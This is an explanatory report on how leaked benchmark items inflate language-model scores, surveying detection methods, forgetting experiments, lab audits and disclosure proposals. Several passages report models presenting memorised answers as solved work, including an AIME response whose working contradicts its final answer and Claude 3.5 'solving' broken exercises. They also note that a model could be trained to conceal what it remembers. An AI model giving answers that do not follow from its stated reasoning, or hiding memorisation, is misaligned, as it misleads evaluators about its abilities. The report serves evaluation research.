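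Singh and colleagues concluded that many labs had underestimated the effect of contamination because their rules or thresholds flagged too many harmless matches or missed too many leaked items. Using the best rule and threshold for each benchmark, they estimated that contamination raised the 65-billion-parameter Llama's score by 18 points on HumanEval and by at least 10 on each of HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the gains were roughly 2 to 8 points.

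Larger models gained more from contamination in about half of the combinations, perhaps because they can make better use of leaked items. But on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PIQA, the larger Llama models gained less because they already did well and had less room to improve. An estimate for one model therefore can't be used for another, even if both trained on the same data.

Nobody knows which items gave a model an advantage, so Singh and colleagues judged each rule by the size and significance of the gain it detected. This is partly circular, because a rule that happened to flag easy questions would also look good. They acknowledge this risk, which also applies to Meta's estimates for Llama 3.

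### Harmless matches and uneven difficulty

Text matching can flag harmless overlap in answer options as well as in stock phrases. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different MMLU algebra questions that share a long run of text because both offer the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True".

The way text is split into tokens can make this worse. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-language models, notes that one common tokenizer uses 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, so an 8-gram covers less than two words. The Jais tokenizer uses 1.86 tokens per word, so an 8-gram covers about four. The team also reviewed matches before removing anything and kept those it judged to be false positives.

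Even a complete copy of a question may not include the answer. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024) found that a public training set contained a science question about insulating an icehouse. The page listed all four options but didn't mark the right one.

Flagged questions can also be harder than the rest, as they probably were in GPT-4's LSAT evaluation. In results Singh and colleagues collected from earlier reports, the estimated gains for Google's largest PaLM model ranged from −5.8 to 3.5 points. For FLAN, another Google model, one estimate was −10.6. Small clean subsets may explain some of these figures. But if differences in difficulty can lower an estimate by several points, they can also raise one by as much.

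The two groups aren't fully separate either. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicate questions within all the common benchmarks they examined, and sometimes across benchmarks. A leaked question can therefore help a model answer a similar one in the clean subset, which makes the estimated gain too small.

### Forgetting during long training

A leaked item may also matter less if the model sees it early and then trains on a lot of other text. Bordt and colleagues tested this by inserting benchmark questions into training data a fixed number of times. They compared the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on 10,000 others they had kept out. Both groups had the same mix of benchmarks, so differences in difficulty should have little effect on the comparison.

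The Chinchilla rule of thumb recommends training a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that length, four exposures to the leaked questions gave a model with 774 million parameters an advantage of about 15 points on them. A model with 124 million parameters, trained for 15 times the recommended length, had no detectable advantage even after 12 exposures.

The researchers then tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by inserting four benchmarks into its training data four times each, partway through training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

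Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of an update made at step t₁ has shrunk by step t₂ to this fraction of its original size:

w = (1 − γₜ₁₊₁λ) × (1 − γₜ₁₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜ₂λ)

In their experiments, models forgot even faster than this. They used the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten what it saw in the first 40% of its training, while Llama 3 405B had forgotten only the first 10%. Much of a large model's training data could therefore still affect its scores.

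The experiments covered only exact copies, pre-training, and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Forgetting also depended on new text, and some of the advantage remained when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Questions spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, and a popular benchmark with copies on many websites is likely to be spread out this way. Leaks in fine-tuning data are a greater concern because little training follows to erase their effect.

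### A freshly written test

Another way to measure the effect is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write GSM1k, 1,205 problems in the same style, without help from language models, and matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's.

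GSM8K and the newer GSM1k seem close in difficulty. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
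| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The leading models lost little or nothing. The standard error of these changes is about 1 point for a model that scores above 90%, so the test could have missed a small loss but not one of 5 points. GPT-4's result is reassuring because OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in the model's training data. The team suspected that the strongest models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. The Mistral models support this. Only the largest showed no sign of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have decontaminated the data for that model alone.

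Contamination was probably not the only cause of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests some memorisation. But Math-Shepherd assigned it a fairly low probability and still lost 7.2 points. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

GSM1k would also miss the kind of gain that Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR. If training on near-copies of test items makes a model better at that whole type of problem, its scores on GSM8K and GSM1k rise together. The GSM8K score is then still a fair guide to how well the model handles new problems of that type, but not to its reasoning in general.

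The team ran this test between April and July 2024, on arithmetic that the best models at the time had nearly mastered, so the results can't rule out inflated scores for current models on harder benchmarks.

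## What do labs report now, and what are they asked to disclose?

For newer models and harder benchmarks, most evidence of contamination comes from the labs, because only they can search their training data. Between November 2025 and April 2026, two leading labs published detailed accounts of contamination they had found despite their precautions.

### Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters that the company ran on the training data:

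- Exact matching removed any document that contained at least five of a benchmark's question-answer pairs word for word.
- Approximate matching, for longer test items, dropped any document with more than 40% overlap with a benchmark, measured in 20-grams.
- A search for canary strings dropped marked documents, and sometimes whole collections of related ones.

The first two filters have gaps. Exact matching keeps a web page that discusses a single exam question, because the page contains only one question-answer pair. Approximate matching can miss lightly edited copies. A 100-token passage has 81 20-grams, and each changed token can break 20 of them, so three well-spaced changes leave 21 intact, or 26%, which is below the filter's limit.

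Anthropic then searched the data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers from the benchmarks it reports. It found little contamination for many of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. But the filters had failed to remove rephrased questions from the AIME mathematics competition, along with official solutions and answers written by other models.

Opus 4.5's response to one AIME question also suggested memorisation. The task is to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has a least common multiple of 2025. The answer is m + n, where m/n is that probability in lowest terms.

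Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A suitable subset needs at least one divisor that contains 3⁴ and at least one that contains 5². Twelve of the divisors lack 3⁴, ten lack 5², and eight lack both. The number of suitable subsets is therefore:

32,768 − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904

This count already excludes the empty set. The probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, so the correct answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

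Opus 4.5 reached 27,904 but subtracted the empty set a second time, which gave 27,903. The fraction 27,903/32,768 doesn't simplify, so by its own working the model's answer should have been 27,903 + 32,768 = 60,671. It wrote out that sum but gave the result as 237.

The model may have done a correct calculation that it didn't write down, but the leaked solutions make memorisation more likely. Transcripts like this can't show how often the model relied on memory, because a remembered answer with correct working would look normal.

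Anthropic's account of its filters gives no overlap figures for individual benchmarks and no clean-subset scores. The company called decontamination "an imperfect science" and asked benchmark designers to add canary strings to their files. It also asked people who run the tests to add the strings to models' responses, since those responses can also end up in training data.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified (February 2026)

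SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. The original fix, called the gold patch, is usually on the web.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two issues with the benchmark. The first is that many of its tests are flawed. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests require a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentions.

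The second problem is contamination, which helps a model more when the tests are flawed, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the missing name. OpenAI first noticed signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

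To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out memorized details. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and staff reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

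All three models reproduced parts of gold patches or problem descriptions, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identification number and produced the exact changes in the gold patch.
- GPT-5.2 received the identification number and part of the description. It produced the gold patch, including a condition about passwords that the prompt hadn't mentioned.
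- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But these are lines that the gold patch deletes, so they were in the project's public code, and a model taking the test would receive them anyway.

The Opus example is therefore weaker evidence that the model had memorised a solution, although it clearly remembered the project's code.

OpenAI's audit gave one example per model but no contamination rate, so readers can't tell whether the models had memorized a handful of solutions or hundreds. OpenAI also reported that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but gave no figures. The audit is good evidence that some solutions leaked, but it doesn't establish how much they raised scores or support the company's broader conclusion that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure to it.

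OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of similar problems. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination on that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

### Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026)

Six weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledged signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a version with other programming languages, but argued that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

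To test this, Anthropic used a Claude model as an auditor. The auditor compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it. It counted copied comments as evidence, along with identical code where a programmer could have written something different. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any correct solution would have. A separate program also searched for copied comments.

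The company removed a problem if any attempt by any of the models looked memorised, and then scored the models again on the rest. Since no single cut-off is obviously right, it repeated this for the full range of thresholds. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead throughout. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8–15% of each benchmark, its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The last column below subtracts that maximum from each lead:

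| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points | Lead at 0.7, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

A 3.5-point change in the lead is large given how few problems the filter removed. If it removed 15% of a benchmark, the lead on those problems must have been about 23 points larger than on the others (3.5 ÷ 0.15). Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems, which the older models couldn't solve by themselves. The filter could also explain part of the difference, because it tends to remove problems that at least one model solved. A patch that closely resembles the gold patch usually passes the tests.

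The comparison is good evidence that copied patches don't account for most of the lead. It can't show how much memorisation raised the 93.9% score itself, because the older models may have memorised solutions too. The auditor could also miss cases where a model had memorised what a fix had to do but wrote different code.

That last possibility matters for the problems that OpenAI's audit found flawed. Mythos Preview failed about 30 of the 500 problems on average, so it must have solved more than 50 of the 82 flawed ones. A stronger model might infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or it might have memorized the requirement in training. Anthropic's analysis does not examine these problems separately.

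Anthropic had filtered out images that matched those in CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. But when it searched the pre-training data for answers with distinctive wording, it found most of the question-answer pairs as text. It then wrote held-out variants of 100 items, rewriting the questions to have different answers but similar difficulty. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest.

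Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored higher on the variants than on the originals. This makes a large benefit from memorised answers unlikely, even though most of the answers had leaked. But with 100 items, a score of about 86% has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so the test could miss a small benefit. The variants may also have been slightly easier, since all three did better on them. And where only the question changed, a model that remembered the chart could still have had an advantage.

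Anthropic found a large share of the images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, in its training data. MMMU-Pro draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Only a few of its questions were suitable for rewriting, and those weren't typical of the rest, so Anthropic left the benchmark out of its results. Anthropic avoided publishing a score it couldn't interpret, but it also didn't disclose how many images had leaked.

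BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, against 83.7% for Opus 4.6. Some of the answers had leaked online, so Anthropic ran the test again without web access or a separate reasoning stage. The model still got 24.0% right, but in some of the longer responses it had worked out the answer from facts it already knew. Anthropic therefore considered the 15.1% accuracy in responses of up to 5,000 tokens a better upper limit on memorisation.

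Memorisation need not have raised the main score by 15.1 points, because the model could have found many of the same answers by searching. If it had memorised 15.1% of the answers and got all of those questions right, it would have scored about 84.6% on the other questions. The estimated gain from memorisation would then be 2.3 points, which is small compared with the overall score of 86.9% but is most of the 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6. The share of memorised answers could also be higher than 15.1%, since a model might recognise an answer during a search that it couldn't recall unaided.

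A model with web access can also find leaked answers during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions and had Opus 4.6 read the transcripts. Any answer the model had taken from such a source counted as wrong.

Anthropic ran all these checks on its own model, Mythos Preview, and gave only selected partners access to it. Most outside researchers therefore couldn't repeat even the checks that don't require the training data.

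### What outside researchers ask for

Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer who publishes a score on a public benchmark should also release the training data or report how much of the benchmark overlaps with it. They leave the choice of method to the developer. They compare this disclosure with statistics, where researchers are expected to publish confidence intervals with their results.

They examined the main models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. A developer passed if its training data was public, or if it reported specific overlap figures and explained its method. Filtering the data in advance could count as reporting zero overlap. Only nine developers passed:

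| Result | Developers |
|---|---|
| Passed: public training data | EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI, BigCode |
| Passed: published analysis or filtering | OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer, Apple |
| Failed: too little detail about the method | Google |
| Failed: no analysis | 20 others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and xAI |

Three of the nine passed only after Zhang and colleagues contacted them. Writer ran the team's program on its training data and found some overlap with 13 of 27 test sets. Alibaba added an analysis to its Qwen2 report, and Apple specified which benchmarks it had filtered out.

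Labs could pass with incomplete or unreliable figures. OpenAI passed with overlap figures for six of GPT-4's eight public test sets, and Alibaba with figures for eight of 14. The survey didn't judge the quality of the methods.

Some of the developers that failed the survey's criteria have since disclosed more. Nvidia's 2026 Nemotron report gives the number of benchmark questions that matched its post-training data. Anthropic now explains its filters and some of its checks, but it would be hard to score by the same criteria, because its use of filters could count as reporting zero overlap, yet the company found test items that had passed through them.

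### A shared protocol and its alternatives

To make developers' overlap figures comparable, Zhang and colleagues proposed a protocol that doesn't require outsiders to see private training data:

1. An outside group publishes the test items and the programs for measuring overlap.
2. The developer runs the first program on its training data and returns overlap figures for each test item.
3. The outside group combines these into figures for each benchmark and publishes them.

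Running the first program takes the most computation because it has to read the whole training set. Once the outside group has the figures for each item, it can try different ways of combining them with little further computation. But the group still has to trust that the developer searched all the relevant data. The team's version also relies on n-gram matching, so it would miss paraphrased test items.

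Meta, Cohere and Writer showed interest, but few developers adopted the protocol. Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of incentives to be transparent. Critics have more grounds to question the scores of a developer that reports high overlap than those of a competitor that reports nothing. The team therefore now asks developers to publish figures by any method first, and treats a common standard as a later step.

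They also consider three ways to limit or detect contamination without the developer's cooperation, and recommend using them alongside overlap reports.

Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation in a model's responses. One method gives the model a benchmark's name and the start of an item, then checks whether it can complete the item. Another checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to even the least predictable words in a test item. A third looks for signs that the model has memorised the order of the items in the published file.

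Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic had reported a breakthrough on hacking exercises, but an outside research organisation, Transluce, found that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken exercises by producing memorised answers. But tests for memorised answers can miss items that appeared only a few times in training, and a developer could train a model not to reveal what it remembers. OpenAI's questioning of its competitors' models has the same weakness, since a model that can't repeat a solution may still have learned from it.

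Private tests keep questions off the web and protect against mistakes in a developer's own account of its training data. Anthropic first wrote that the only puzzles it had used to train Opus 4.5 from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, were the public training puzzles. It then issued a correction saying it had also used the public test puzzles, and replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set, which it had not used for training. However, private tests require everyone to trust whoever holds the questions, unless that organisation shares them with an independent reviewer.

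Tests avoid contamination if they are newer than the model's training data. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended, against 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Leaked solutions can't explain that result, although six problems are a small sample. A test soon loses this advantage, because developers train later models on more recent data. Some benchmarks regularly add new questions, but this costs money and makes scores from different dates harder to compare.
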